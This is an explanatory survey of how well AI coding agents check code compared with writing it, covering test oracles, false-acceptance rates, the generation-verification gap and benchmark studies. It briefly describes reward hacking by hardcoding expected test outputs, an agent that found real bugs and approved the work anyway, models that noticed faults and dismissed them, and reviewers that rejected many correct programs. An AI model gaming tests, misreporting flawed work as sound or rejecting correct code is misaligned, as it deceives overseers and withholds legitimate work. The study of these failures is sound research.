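# Whether AI coding systems can check software as well as they can write it

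## What writing code and checking code each involve

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software from a description in ordinary language. Earlier tools completed a line or a function while a programmer typed, but current agents can spend hours building a whole application, often with more code than the person who asked for it will ever read. Someone or something still has to check that the result is correct, and the agent that wrote it is the obvious candidate. Checking code is a separate skill from writing it, and how well agents check code largely determines how much human supervision software development still needs.

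In a coding agent, a language model (a neural network that produces text) receives a task and a set of tools. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and uses the output to choose its next step, repeating this until it reports that the task is done. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that resolving a single reported issue in an existing project often takes more than 40 steps, and that misreading the request at the start can affect all of them. But software has safeguards that most other work lacks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several: the agent can work in an isolated environment, version control shows exactly what it changed, and people can often reverse a bad change.

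### One feature, from request to operation

An online shop's owner might ask an agent for a refund feature that lets support staff refund orders but requires a manager's approval for refunds above 500 euros. This request is the *specification*, the statement of what the software must do. A specification can be written in prose, as here, or in formal logic.

*Generation* is producing software, whether one function or a whole system. The agent finds the existing code for orders and payments, writes a function that compares the amount with 500, and adds a button to the staff page. It then submits the result as a *pull request*, a proposed change that goes to review before anyone merges it into the codebase.

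*Verification* means establishing, by any method, whether software meets its specification. A reviewer can read the code, or a test can run it on a chosen input and compare its behaviour with the right answer. Suppose refunds above 500 euros must wait for a manager and all others should go through. If the agent wrote "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", the code would wrongly hold a refund of exactly 500 euros. Tests at 499 and 501 would pass, and only a test at 500 would expose the bug. A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it passes wrong software and a *false rejection* when it fails correct software. Its *recall* is the share of the real bugs that it finds.

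An agent can run *visible tests* while it works, but *held-out tests* are hidden from it and used only for scoring. An agent could pass every visible test by writing the expected answers for 499, 500 and 501 into the code and leaving the rest of the function broken. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure.

*Validation* means checking whether the software does what its users need. Suppose a support worker splits an 800-euro refund into two of 400. The code pays both without approval, and this fully complies with the specification. But the owner wanted to limit how much one employee could give away and never thought of splitting. Comparing the code with the specification, however carefully, will not reveal this problem, because finding it requires knowing why the owner wanted a limit.

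An *integration test* checks whether separately built parts work correctly together. If the refund function sends amounts in euros and the payment service reads them as cents, each part can pass its own tests while a customer owed 500 euros receives five. Agents make this sort of mistake. In March 2026, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, described a tool for making video games that a single agent had built. Characters appeared on the screen but did not respond to the controls, because the connection between the character definitions and the running game was broken. Nothing visible to the user showed where the fault was.

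*Production monitoring* starts once staff are using the feature. It means watching the running software through alerts, logs and measurements to detect, locate and repair faults. An alert on the number of refunds per employee might catch the splitting trick within a week, but the shop would already have lost money.

### Why checking looks easier than finding

Solving a Sudoku means filling a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, which can require trying and abandoning many candidates. Checking a finished grid takes 27 short inspections, one for each row, column and box, and a quick look to confirm that the printed clues are unchanged. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, uses the puzzle as a clear example of a task that is far easier to verify than to solve. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification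 costs*, gives the more extreme example of two 1,000-digit prime numbers multiplied together. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. Cook applies this to generative AI, whose unreliability matters less when its output is that easy to check.

Computer science has a formal version of the intuition that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Roughly, the class P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and the class NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed answer. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find.

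Wei applies the idea to software, arguing that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, yet almost anyone can quickly verify that it is working properly. This is partly right, in that a few minutes of clicking will show whether pages load and photographs appear, and was enough to expose the dead controls in the game maker. But it would probably miss the refund wrongly held at exactly 500 euros, because working properly means handling every input correctly, and a person clicking through the software tries only a handful.

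### Why software often breaks the intuition

The difference can be put exactly. Let $S(x, y)$ mean that output $y$ is acceptable on input $x$. A program $p$ meets the specification when

$$S(x, p(x)) \text{ holds for every } x.$$

A Sudoku checker has only one grid to inspect. A refund function has to be right for every amount, order, employee and state of the database, and tests cover only a sample of these cases. A wrong program will eventually fail a test, and one failure is enough to refute it, but no number of passes can confirm that a program is right, because it could still fail on an untried input. A type checker or a proof checker returns a definite verdict each time, so *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks program testing below type checking, compilation and proof checking as a source of feedback.

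No checking procedure can remove this difficulty for every program. Alan Turing proved in 1937 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. For any program $q$, one can write a refund function that first runs $q$ and then handles the refund correctly. This function meets the refund specification exactly when $q$ halts. A checker that worked on every refund function would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists. Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends this result to every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

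The theorem matters less in practice than it seems to, because it only rules out a single procedure that can check every program. People can still check a particular function, and sensible programmers write code plain enough to make that possible.

The need for a *test oracle* causes more everyday trouble. An oracle is the source of the right answer that a test compares with the program's behaviour. The rules of Sudoku are a perfect oracle, and the refund specification works well enough as one for the 501-euro case. Nobody has the right answer available for a program that forecasts next month's refunds, and testers call this the oracle problem. It gets worse when the software itself contains a language model because, as Huo and colleagues observe, the same query may then have several equally acceptable answers. A test then has to allow for this variation and still catch real failures.

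Some oracles take little effort to create but catch only a few kinds of error. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude agents rewrite ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. They then fuzz tested both the new and the human-written versions, running each program on random or mutated input and watching for crashes and hangs. A crash is wrong whatever the input, so the tester does not need to know the correct output. By this measure, the agents' programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones and often more so, though they were more likely to hang. This is evidence of robustness, but the test would not catch a search tool that prints the wrong lines without crashing or hanging.

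To check behaviour against the manuals, the same workflow needed a richer oracle, most of which the agents built. They turned each manual into a checklist of every documented behaviour, then turned the entries into test cases. The team added public tests where these existed. The weakness of any such arrangement is that the tests and the code can share the same mistake. In the refund example, if a model reads "above 500" as "500 or more" when writing both the test and the code, the test will pass despite the bug.

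Specifications rarely capture everything people want. Even the long-established Linux manuals had ambiguities and gaps. Shafique and colleagues had the agent list each one and suggest a resolution, and a human operator then decided. This procedure is sound for gaps the agent notices, but the operator would be asked about the split refund only if the agent had already thought of it.

### What it means for the two skills to separate

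*Separation* is the general term for being good at writing code without being equally good at checking it, or the reverse. People who report separation can mean quite different things by it, and these have different remedies.

The model may lack the skill to check code. Such a model would find nothing wrong with a refund function that pays twice when two employees click at the same moment, however anyone phrased the question. Better prompts will not help much in that case. Finding the bug takes a more capable model or another method of checking.

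A model may also have the skill to check code but not use it. The engineer who built Anthropic's multi-agent system wrote that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA agent" (QA is quality assurance, or testing software before release). In early runs, Claude found real problems, then judged them unimportant and approved the work anyway. The engineer also found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generating agent critical of its own work.

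*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures unused skill in models that write their own tests to choose among their own candidate programs. Such a model may choose badly because its tests don't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, which is missing skill, or because the selection rule ignores differences that the tests reveal, which is unused skill. The obvious rule is to pick the candidate that passes the most tests. A method named CodeT instead uses patterns of agreement between candidates and tests. With 50 candidates per problem, CodeT beat simple counting by 6.08 percentage points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 3.70 points at 3 billion and 3.44 at 7 billion. These models are small and the gain shrinks with size, but all of it comes from better use of tests the models had already written. Researchers reserve the term *generation-verification gap* for a related quantity,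 the improvement in a model's results when its own verdicts are used to filter or weight its outputs.

A model may also have the skill and use it, but too unreliably for anyone to depend on. After several rounds of prompt revision, Anthropic's evaluator graded work in a way its engineer found reasonable, but it still missed bugs in deeply nested features. Such misses matter to a team thinking of dropping human review. Suppose the team receives 200 pull requests a month, 20 of them faulty, and its automated checker catches 90 per cent of the faulty ones. Two faulty changes still get through every month. If the checker also rejects 5 per cent of the 180 sound ones, it wrongly sends back nine. Whether the team can accept this depends on whether the two missed faults are minor, such as misaligned buttons, or serious, such as a bug that allows unlimited refunds.

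### The dispute over which is harder

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. For software, Christiano's claim assumes that the person checking can interact with the program, gets a clear explanation of what the author did and why, and can have the author write good tests. If this is right, people can hand work to AI systems and use other AI systems to help supervise it. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, says in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large codebase, but that once a model points to a possible bug, deciding whether it is real is much easier than finding it.

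John Wentworth's 2022 post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* disputes the principle that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Wentworth argues that the intuition comes from problems in NP, which are by definition easy to check, so the principle amounts to claiming that checking is easier wherever checking is easy. The post's counterexample is the halting problem, since it is trivial to write a program that halts but impossible in general to verify that an arbitrary program does.

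Christiano replied that a client need not accept arbitrary programs, and can send back one that does not obviously halt and ask for a plainer one. Security works similarly. It is extremely hard to tell whether code has a vulnerability, but fairly easy to verify a correct claim that it has one, if necessary by carrying out the attack. Wentworth answered that the verifier must handle any input, and that an adversary will look for cases that fool both the verifier and the client. Another participant asked what repeatedly reporting and fixing problems is supposed to lead to, since it never gives grounds for believing that none remain.

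The real disagreement seems to lie in that last objection. A single bad input, which anyone can run, is enough to show that a function has a bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers all inputs. Christiano's argument is therefore a good case for AI reviewers that report faults, and a much weaker one for trusting an AI reviewer that reports none. One way round the problem is to require the author to supply a proof that the code is correct. According to a further reply under the post, deciding whether an arbitrary program computes a given function is unsolvable, but checking a supplied proof that it does is easy, which is the idea behind formal proof. The question also matters well beyond software. In a later essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces most of his differences with Christiano over AI to it, because if solutions are generally easy to verify, delegation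 is viable almost everywhere.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that, for coding agents, the classical intuition that checking a solution is easier than producing one is now reversing. The paper holds that complex candidate solutions are no longer difficult to produce, and that verifying them reliably is the harder problem.

Others expect the two abilities to improve together, and the evidence partly supports this. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares how well models solve problems with how well they judge proposed solutions, using balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Averaged over all problems, judging improved almost linearly with solving ability, but on hard problems alone it barely improved. Anthropic's experience fits this only partly. When its engineer moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to the stronger Opus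 4.6, the separate evaluator became unnecessary on tasks the generating agent could now handle well alone, but it still helped with the parts at the edge of that agent's ability. However, that evaluator was clicking through the running application, so it wasn't relying only on its own reasoning about the code.

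## Measuring whether checking keeps up with writing

Everyday use shows little about how well a model checks code. An agent that approves everything it writes looks like a good checker as long as most of its work is right. A proper test needs programs already known to be correct or incorrect. The model judges each one, and the evaluator counts its mistakes on correct and incorrect programs separately.

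### Three rates and what follows from them

Let $p$ be the share of candidate programs that are correct, $a$ the share of correct programs that the checker accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong programs that it accepts. False rejections then occur at the rate $1-a$ and false acceptances at the rate $b$. The share of accepted programs that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}.$$

Suppose a writer produces 2,000 programs and gets 80 per cent of them right, and a checker has $a=0.95$ and $b=0.40$. The checker accepts 1,520 of the 1,600 correct programs and 160 of the 400 wrong ones. Of the 1,680 accepted programs, 90.5 per cent are correct, 10.5 percentage points more than in the unchecked output.

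Suppose a stronger writer gets 95 per cent of programs right, and its remaining errors are subtler, so $b$ rises to 0.80 while $a$ stays at 0.95. The checker accepts 1,805 of the 1,900 correct programs and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. Checking raises the share of correct programs only from 95 to 95.8 per cent. The checker also rejects 115 programs, 95 of which are correct.

The gain shrinks for two reasons. A writer that is right 95 per cent of the time leaves at most five points to gain, so even with $b$ still at 0.40 the gain would have been just 2.8 points. The rest of the drop comes from the errors being subtler, which raises $b$. Checking multiplies the odds that a program is correct by $a/b$, so a checker with $a=b$ adds nothing, however good the writer is. In the first case the factor is about 2.4, which turns odds of 4 to 1 into 9.5 to 1. In the second it is about 1.2, which turns odds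 of 19 to 1 into roughly 22.6 to 1.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for ten models working as terminal agents, which carry out tasks by typing commands. The first complete solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was correct 49.2 per cent of the time. Its own checks passed 91.5 per cent of the correct solutions and caught 49.6 per cent of the wrong ones. The formula predicts that about 63.8 per cent of the solutions it passed were correct, close to the measured 64.2 per cent. Qwen3.5-9B, the weakest writer of the ten, had a correct first complete solution only 12 per cent of the time but caught 69.8 per cent of its errors. This looks like the second worked case, in which better writers make errors that are harder to catch, but each agent checked its own work, so these figures can't separate the effect of changing the writer from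 the effect of changing the checker.

### Setting up a fair test

Writing and checking need to be tested on the same tasks. If a model scores 80 per cent on a writing benchmark and 60 per cent on a bug-finding benchmark, the second benchmark may be harder. *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment* (2026) avoids this by using the same 131 programming problems for both. A model writes four programs for each problem, a ranker orders them, and the evaluation scores both the writing and the ranking.

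Pooling verdicts across tasks causes a less obvious error. A checker that accepted every program for easy tasks and rejected every program for hard ones would have respectable overall figures, even though it could not tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a mild case on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. One checker of patches (proposed code changes) had a 0.79 chance of scoring a correct patch above a wrong one across all tasks, but a 0.75 chance within a task.

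A strong checker may also solve the problem itself and compare answers, in which case the test partly measures writing again. *Variation in Verification* found that its checkers did this, and on hard problems 39.1 per cent of their false rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. Testers can account for this by recording how well the checker does when it answers directly. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which used questions about videos, the small model Phi-3.5 answered 32.5 per cent correctly by itself but reached 51.8 per cent when choosing among another model's answers, so it could judge answers that it could not produce. But taking the most common answer without any checker would have given 58.9 per cent.

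The measurement also needs labels that record which programs are really correct. The agent's own tests are the easiest source to get, but they are unreliable. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a codebase in stages, and only 52.7 per cent of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing also passed the hidden tests. In groups of attempts at the same stage with mixed self-test results, the hidden pass rate was 52.9 per cent for attempts that ended with their own tests passing and 47.9 per cent for those that ended with them failing. Labels based on such tests would therefore barely distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

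Held-out tests are the usual way to label programs as right or wrong, though they too pass some wrong programs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a checker that generated an input exposing a faulty program the benchmark had passed. A checker that rejected this program would be marked as making a false rejection, so a person should review a sample of the cases where the checker and the label disagree. Failing labels also need review. In *FeatureArc*, errors compiling the hidden tests caused 236 of the 1,304 stage failures, often because the agent had left out an expected name or used the wrong type. A checker that considers only behaviour might reasonably pass such a program, so the evaluator has to decide in advance whether to count the program as wrong.

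The label must also describe the version the model checked. Agents keep editing after a check, and GPT-5.5 went from 49.2 per cent correct at its first complete solution to 78.7 per cent at the end. Judging the first check by the final result would count many justified alarms as false ones. Luo and colleagues therefore replayed each agent's commands in a fresh environment up to the first complete solution and ran the official grader on it. This worked for 98 per cent of the attempts they replayed. They used language models to identify that point in each run and what the agent's check had concluded. On 20 hand-checked runs, the labels from the three models used for this matched human labels 77 to 87 per cent of the time, so the published rates include some error from this step.

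A single accuracy figure can make a useless checker look good. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) supplies 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks, so a checker that rejected everything would be right 66 per cent of the time. If 95 per cent of a writer's programs were correct, a checker that accepted everything would be right 95 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this but still combines the two kinds of error. A checker with $a=0.95$ and $b=0.40$ scores 77.5 per cent, and so does one with $a=0.60$ and $b=0.05$. The second might suit code that controls payments, but it rejects two in five correct programs. It is best to report $a$ and $b$ separately, and to compute the share of accepted programs that are correct using the writer's real $p$ rather than the share of correct programs in the test set.

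Measuring false rejection, where a checker rejects a correct program, requires correct programs that differ from one another. *VerifierBench* (2026) had agents build automatic checkers and examined 16 that imposed requirements the task did not justify. For eight of these, the agent had tested its checker only on solutions that already met the unjustified requirement. Testing on more incorrect programs would not have revealed the problem, because a checker that rejects an incorrect program over an unjustified requirement still gives the right verdict.

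Differences in tools and effort can also create an apparent gap between writing and checking. If the writer could run the code and the checker could only read it, a low score for checking may reflect the missing tools. Repeating a check can improve the result, but not always. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026), a checker comparing a successful attempt with a failed one picked the right one 74.7 per cent of the time with one evaluation and 77.4 per cent with 16. Iyengar found that using nine judge calls instead of one added as much as 4.8 points on a set of hard science questions but practically nothing on a set of maths problems, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. A fair comparison fixes the budget and tests whether another attempt at writing would have been a better use of it.

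A comparison of checkers should also keep the candidate patches fixed. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) generates eight patches per SWE-bench task and gives every selection method the same eight. It uses the hidden test results only for scoring. If each method drew new patches, one could score higher just because it happened to draw better ones.

### Judging one's own code

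Suppose model X accepts 60 per cent of the wrong programs it wrote and 40 per cent of those that model Y wrote. X may be worse at catching its own errors, or its errors may be harder for any model to see. Having Y judge both sets can separate the two explanations. If Y also accepts 60 per cent of X's wrong programs and 40 per cent of its own, X's errors are harder to see. If Y accepts 40 per cent of each, X is worse at catching its own errors. Both models should judge wrong answers to the same tasks, without being told which model wrote them.

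*Style, Not Self* (2026) used a neutral judge in this way, asking models to choose between two solutions to short Python problems. Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75.2 per cent of the time. Gemini, judging the same pairs, preferred Claude's 63.4 per cent of the time, so favouritism does not explain all of Claude's preference. Much of the remaining difference came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description at the top of a function, Claude chose that one 84 per cent of the time. After the experimenters removed differences of style from the code, no significant self-preference remained. DeepSeek, which writes tersely, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

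This fits the survey of earlier work in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), which found the clearest self-preference in ratings of free-form text. Results from essay grading are therefore a poor guide to code review. But a model with no preference for its own work can still miss its own errors, because whatever misled it while writing may mislead it again while checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the writer's. Its tasks covered maths, logic and factual knowledge, but not programming. Hiding the author's name would not remove this effect, so a checker from a different model family is worth including in any test.

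### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap its formal definition. A writer $f$ produces an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with probability $f(y\mid x)$, and $J(f)$ is its average true score, which is simply its accuracy when every answer is right or wrong. A checker $g$ gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight, such as 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard". Reweighting the writer's answers gives a new distribution,

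$$f[w(\hat u_g)](y\mid x)\;\propto\; f(y\mid x)\,w(\hat u_g(x,y)),$$

and the gap is the resulting improvement:

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

In the paper's example, a model gives five answers to a question about babysitting wages, three of them correct. The checker keeps two of the correct answers and one of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60 to 66.7 per cent, so the gap is 6.7 points. For accept-or-reject verdicts on a single task, the gap is exactly the acceptance formula minus $p$. Here $p=0.6$, $a=2/3$ and $b=1/2$.

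The *relative* gap is the improvement on each prompt divided by the most that perfect checking could have added, averaged over prompts. If each of the two worked cases above is treated as a single task, their relative gaps are 52 and 15 per cent. A checker does not score lower on this measure merely because the writer left little to correct.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. For each prompt, a model wrote 128 answers and then judged each one once. The main tasks were school and competition mathematics, and none involved code. With nearly all the checking methods, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers. When larger models reasoned before scoring each answer from 1 to 10, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial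 training. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

Mixing writers and checkers of different sizes helps explain why. The table gives the gain in percentage points on school maths problems for four Qwen-2 models, with sizes in billions of parameters. Here the checker's score was the probability it gave to the word "Correct".

| Writer | Checker 0.5B | Checker 1.5B | Checker 7B | Checker 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
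| 0.5B | 3.39 | 8.41 | 13.38 | 24.91 |
| 1.5B | 5.16 | 5.27 | 11.84 | 21.60 |
| 7B | 4.88 | 5.29 | 4.66 | 11.48 |
| 72B | −4.10 | −1.51 | 0.98 | 2.38 |

Gains mostly rise from left to right, as the checker improves, and fall from top to bottom, as the writer improves. The diagonal shows models checking their own work. There the two effects oppose each other, and the gain goes from 3.39 to 5.27, 4.66 and 2.38. The relative gap adjusts for better writers having less room to improve, so its growth means that larger base models removed a larger fraction of their remaining errors in mathematics, even though checking did not consistently add more points.

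The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point for every Qwen-2 model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Four-by-four Sudoku puzzles are easy to check in theory, but only the largest models gained anything from filtering, so a model may be unable to carry out even a simple checking procedure. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles and gained a further 17 points by filtering.

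Some writers use "generation-verification gap" to mean a shortfall in checking. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), for example, a large gap is a problem to fix, whereas in *Mind the Gap* it means that the checker is helping.

### What later work changed

The scaling result does not hold consistently for the models people use. *Mind the Gap* did not find the trend in two of the three instruction-trained families it tested. Lu and colleagues later tested 37 models and found that the newer reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained very little from checking their own answers and most from checking those of other families. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for the older Llama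 3 and Qwen2.5. A gap near zero can therefore mean that a model already checked its work while writing. If a coding agent runs tests before it submits, the gap measured afterwards will understate how much checking contributed.

The claim that strong writers' errors are harder to catch has held up better. In *Variation in Verification*, the same checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 per cent of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 per cent of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak writers' solutions contained contradictions or visible slips, while strong writers' solutions contained an early mistake and followed consistently from it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) partly corrects *Mind the Gap* on factual questions. Its controlled experiments with invented facts found a robust gap, but only for a certain range of exposure to the data.

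None of these studies used code. In the closest test on code, Iyengar checked published programs from 17 models with a benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger test suite to label each one correct or wrong. The share of wrong programs that the original tests accepted rose almost in step with the writing model's ability, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. This is the rise in $b$ assumed in the second worked case, but the checker was a fixed set of tests and not a model, so the result does not show whether a model's checking skill would have grown enough to compensate.

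*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), an earlier paper on the same kind of data, seems to report the opposite, that weaker models have more false positives. Stroebl and colleagues counted the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar counted the share of *wrong* programs that pass. Both findings can be true because a stronger model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes so few of them that its passing programs are still more reliable.

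Resetting the pass mark can partly correct a checker that gives a score instead of a verdict. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, models trained to score answers, on maths problems. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of them accepted more wrong answers from a stronger writer than from a weaker one. After the pass mark was reset so that 90 per cent of each writer's correct answers passed, only nine did, which is what chance would give. A team that upgrades its coding model should therefore measure its checker again, even if the checker hasn't changed.

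### Choosing the best of several attempts

A checker can also choose among several attempts at the same task. If an agent makes $N$ independent attempts and submits one at random from those the checker accepts, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a correct program is

$$\frac{p\,a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big),\qquad s=p\,a+(1-p)\,b.$$

If every task is equally hard, the first worked case's figures give a 76 per cent success rate with one attempt. This is worse than the 80 per cent without a checker, because a false rejection leaves nothing to submit. Two attempts give 88.2 per cent and three give 90.1. More attempts barely help, because the acceptance formula limits the rate to 90.5 per cent. A perfect checker would reach 99.2 per cent with three attempts, because that is how often at least one of them is correct. Checking can also lower the success rate of real agents at $N=1$. On SWE-bench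 Verified, filtering through a language-model checker cut it from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent.

Researchers can measure how often a coding system writes a correct program but fails to select it, and why. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* gave a 7-billion-parameter model up to 500 attempts at each task and had it write tests to choose among them. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the attempts included a correct program for 80.3 per cent of tasks, but the CodeT selection rule chose a correct one for only 54.7 per cent. The best possible use of the same test results would have reached 61.7 per cent. So 7 points of the gap came from the selection rule, and 18.6 came from tests on which right and wrong programs behaved alike. Models tend to be worse at writing tests that distinguish right programs from wrong ones than at solving the problems.

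A better way of reading the checker's judgement can recover some of the loss. A model asked for a whole-number score often gives two attempts the same one, which happened in 27 per cent of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. With no further training, this picked the good attempt over the bad one 77.5 per cent of the time, up from 73.1 per cent with the coarsest scoring. Their full method completed 86.5 per cent of the tasks. A perfect selector choosing from the attempts of every system on the benchmark's leaderboard would complete 98.9 per cent.

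More attempts can even make results worse when accepting a wrong program is harmful. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, so a program that passes after many failures is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty, and treated computation as free. The best number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty was larger than 1, the best number could be zero for a weak model, meaning the model was not worth using for the task.

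## Judging a program by reading it

In the simplest checking task, a model reads a specification and one program and judges whether the program is correct, without running it. This takes little compute and needs no tests.

### What the task demands

The refund function holds payments of 500 euros or more when it should hold only those above 500. A reader needs one counterexample to reject it, which *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines as an input that meets the stated conditions and still makes the claim false. A refund of 500 euros is a counterexample, but a refund of minus 20 is not if the specification covers only positive amounts. To find the error, the reader has to predict what the code will do with 500, work out what the specification requires, and notice the difference. The reader has to rule out every possible counterexample before accepting a program.

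A model has more freedom when writing a program than when reading one, because it can choose an approach it handles well, usually a common one, and any correct program will do. When reading, it has to follow someone else's approach exactly, including a single character that differs from the usual version. Language models are very good at predicting the usual version of a piece of code, which helps them write code but can mislead them when they read it.

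### Plausible but wrong programs

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models on "counterfeits", which are wrong model-written programs that pass some weak check. For HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10 per cent of the tests. Each problem came with five correct programs and five counterfeits, so guessing would score 50 per cent. CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 scored about 60 per cent, mainly because they accepted so many counterfeits as correct. GPT-4 scored about 80 per cent and was not biased towards accepting programs.

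One counterfeit was meant to check that every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket. It only compared the number of each kind, so it accepted `><<>`, where the first bracket closes nothing. The specification listed that string as one to reject. GPT-3.5 judged the program correct, although it handled the same requirement properly when asked to write the function.

Models also mispredicted the output of counterfeits. Given only a program and an input, they often gave the output that a correct program would produce. One counterfeit, a bracket checker, began by returning False for any string containing a closing bracket. When asked for its result on `()`, GPT-4 explained that line away and continued as if the function worked.

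Models were also bad at repairing their own programs. When Gu and colleagues told a model only that its program was wrong, its attempt to fix it usually succeeded less often than a fresh attempt at the problem.

Sometimes a model found a bug but still judged the program correct. One program, meant to pick out words with a given number of consonants, ignored capital letters. GPT-4 pointed this out but assumed that capitals didn't matter. However, one of the examples in the specification contained the name "Mary", and the program got that example wrong.

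Counterfeits from strong models were no harder to judge than those from weak ones. This seems to conflict with the finding in *Variation in Verification* that checkers miss errors from strong models more often. The filter may explain the difference, since it removes many of the weak models' obvious errors before the comparison.

### What later models changed

The best models have since become much better at this. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, gave 14 models 500 tasks from a competition for verification tools. In each task, the model had to judge whether a C program has one stated property, such as always terminating or never writing outside its own memory. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 98.3 per cent of the sound programs and 92.0 per cent of the faulty ones, so when it accepts a program, the odds that the program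 is sound rise about 12-fold. Mistral Large 3 was almost as good on sound programs but accepted half of the faulty ones, so its acceptance only roughly doubles the odds.

These programs are short, with a median of 56 lines. On those of 101 to 200 lines, Opus 4.7 caught only 77.7 per cent of the faults. Qwen3-32B caught 32 per cent, compared with 90 per cent on programs of up to 25 lines. For most models, accuracy on correct programs hardly changed with length, so a user who saw only correct code would not notice the decline in fault detection.

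Across the 14 models, missed faults outnumbered false alarms by 7.2 to 1. Bayer and colleagues had Opus 4.7 sort the misses by cause. In 44 per cent, the tested model had overlooked the input or path that triggers the fault, and in 27 per cent it had described the fault and then dismissed it, as GPT-4 did with the capital letters. Devstral 2, for example, checked a program that writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure. It worked out both sizes but called the extra byte acceptable because it would not cause a crash, although the task had asked whether the program stays within its memory.

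Optional reasoning modes were off in these runs, so the figures may understate what some models can do. Turning reasoning on raised the share of faults that Qwen3-32B detected from 56.9 to 77.8 per cent, with almost no extra false alarms, but it did not help the smaller Qwen3-8B.

### Rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found the opposite error. They paired correct solutions to more than 700 short tasks with buggy versions and asked five models whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest added a request for a fix if the answer was no. The table gives the results on HumanEval. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of correct programs the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of buggy programs it accepted.

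| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

For most of the models, the longer prompts reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections, sometimes adding far more errors than they removed. On MBPP, a set of beginners' Python tasks, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix removed nearly all of its 19 false acceptances but added 267 false rejections.

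These prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the model could not use the explanation to reason its way to a better verdict. The longest prompt also gave further instructions only for a "no", which may have led the model to expect a fault.

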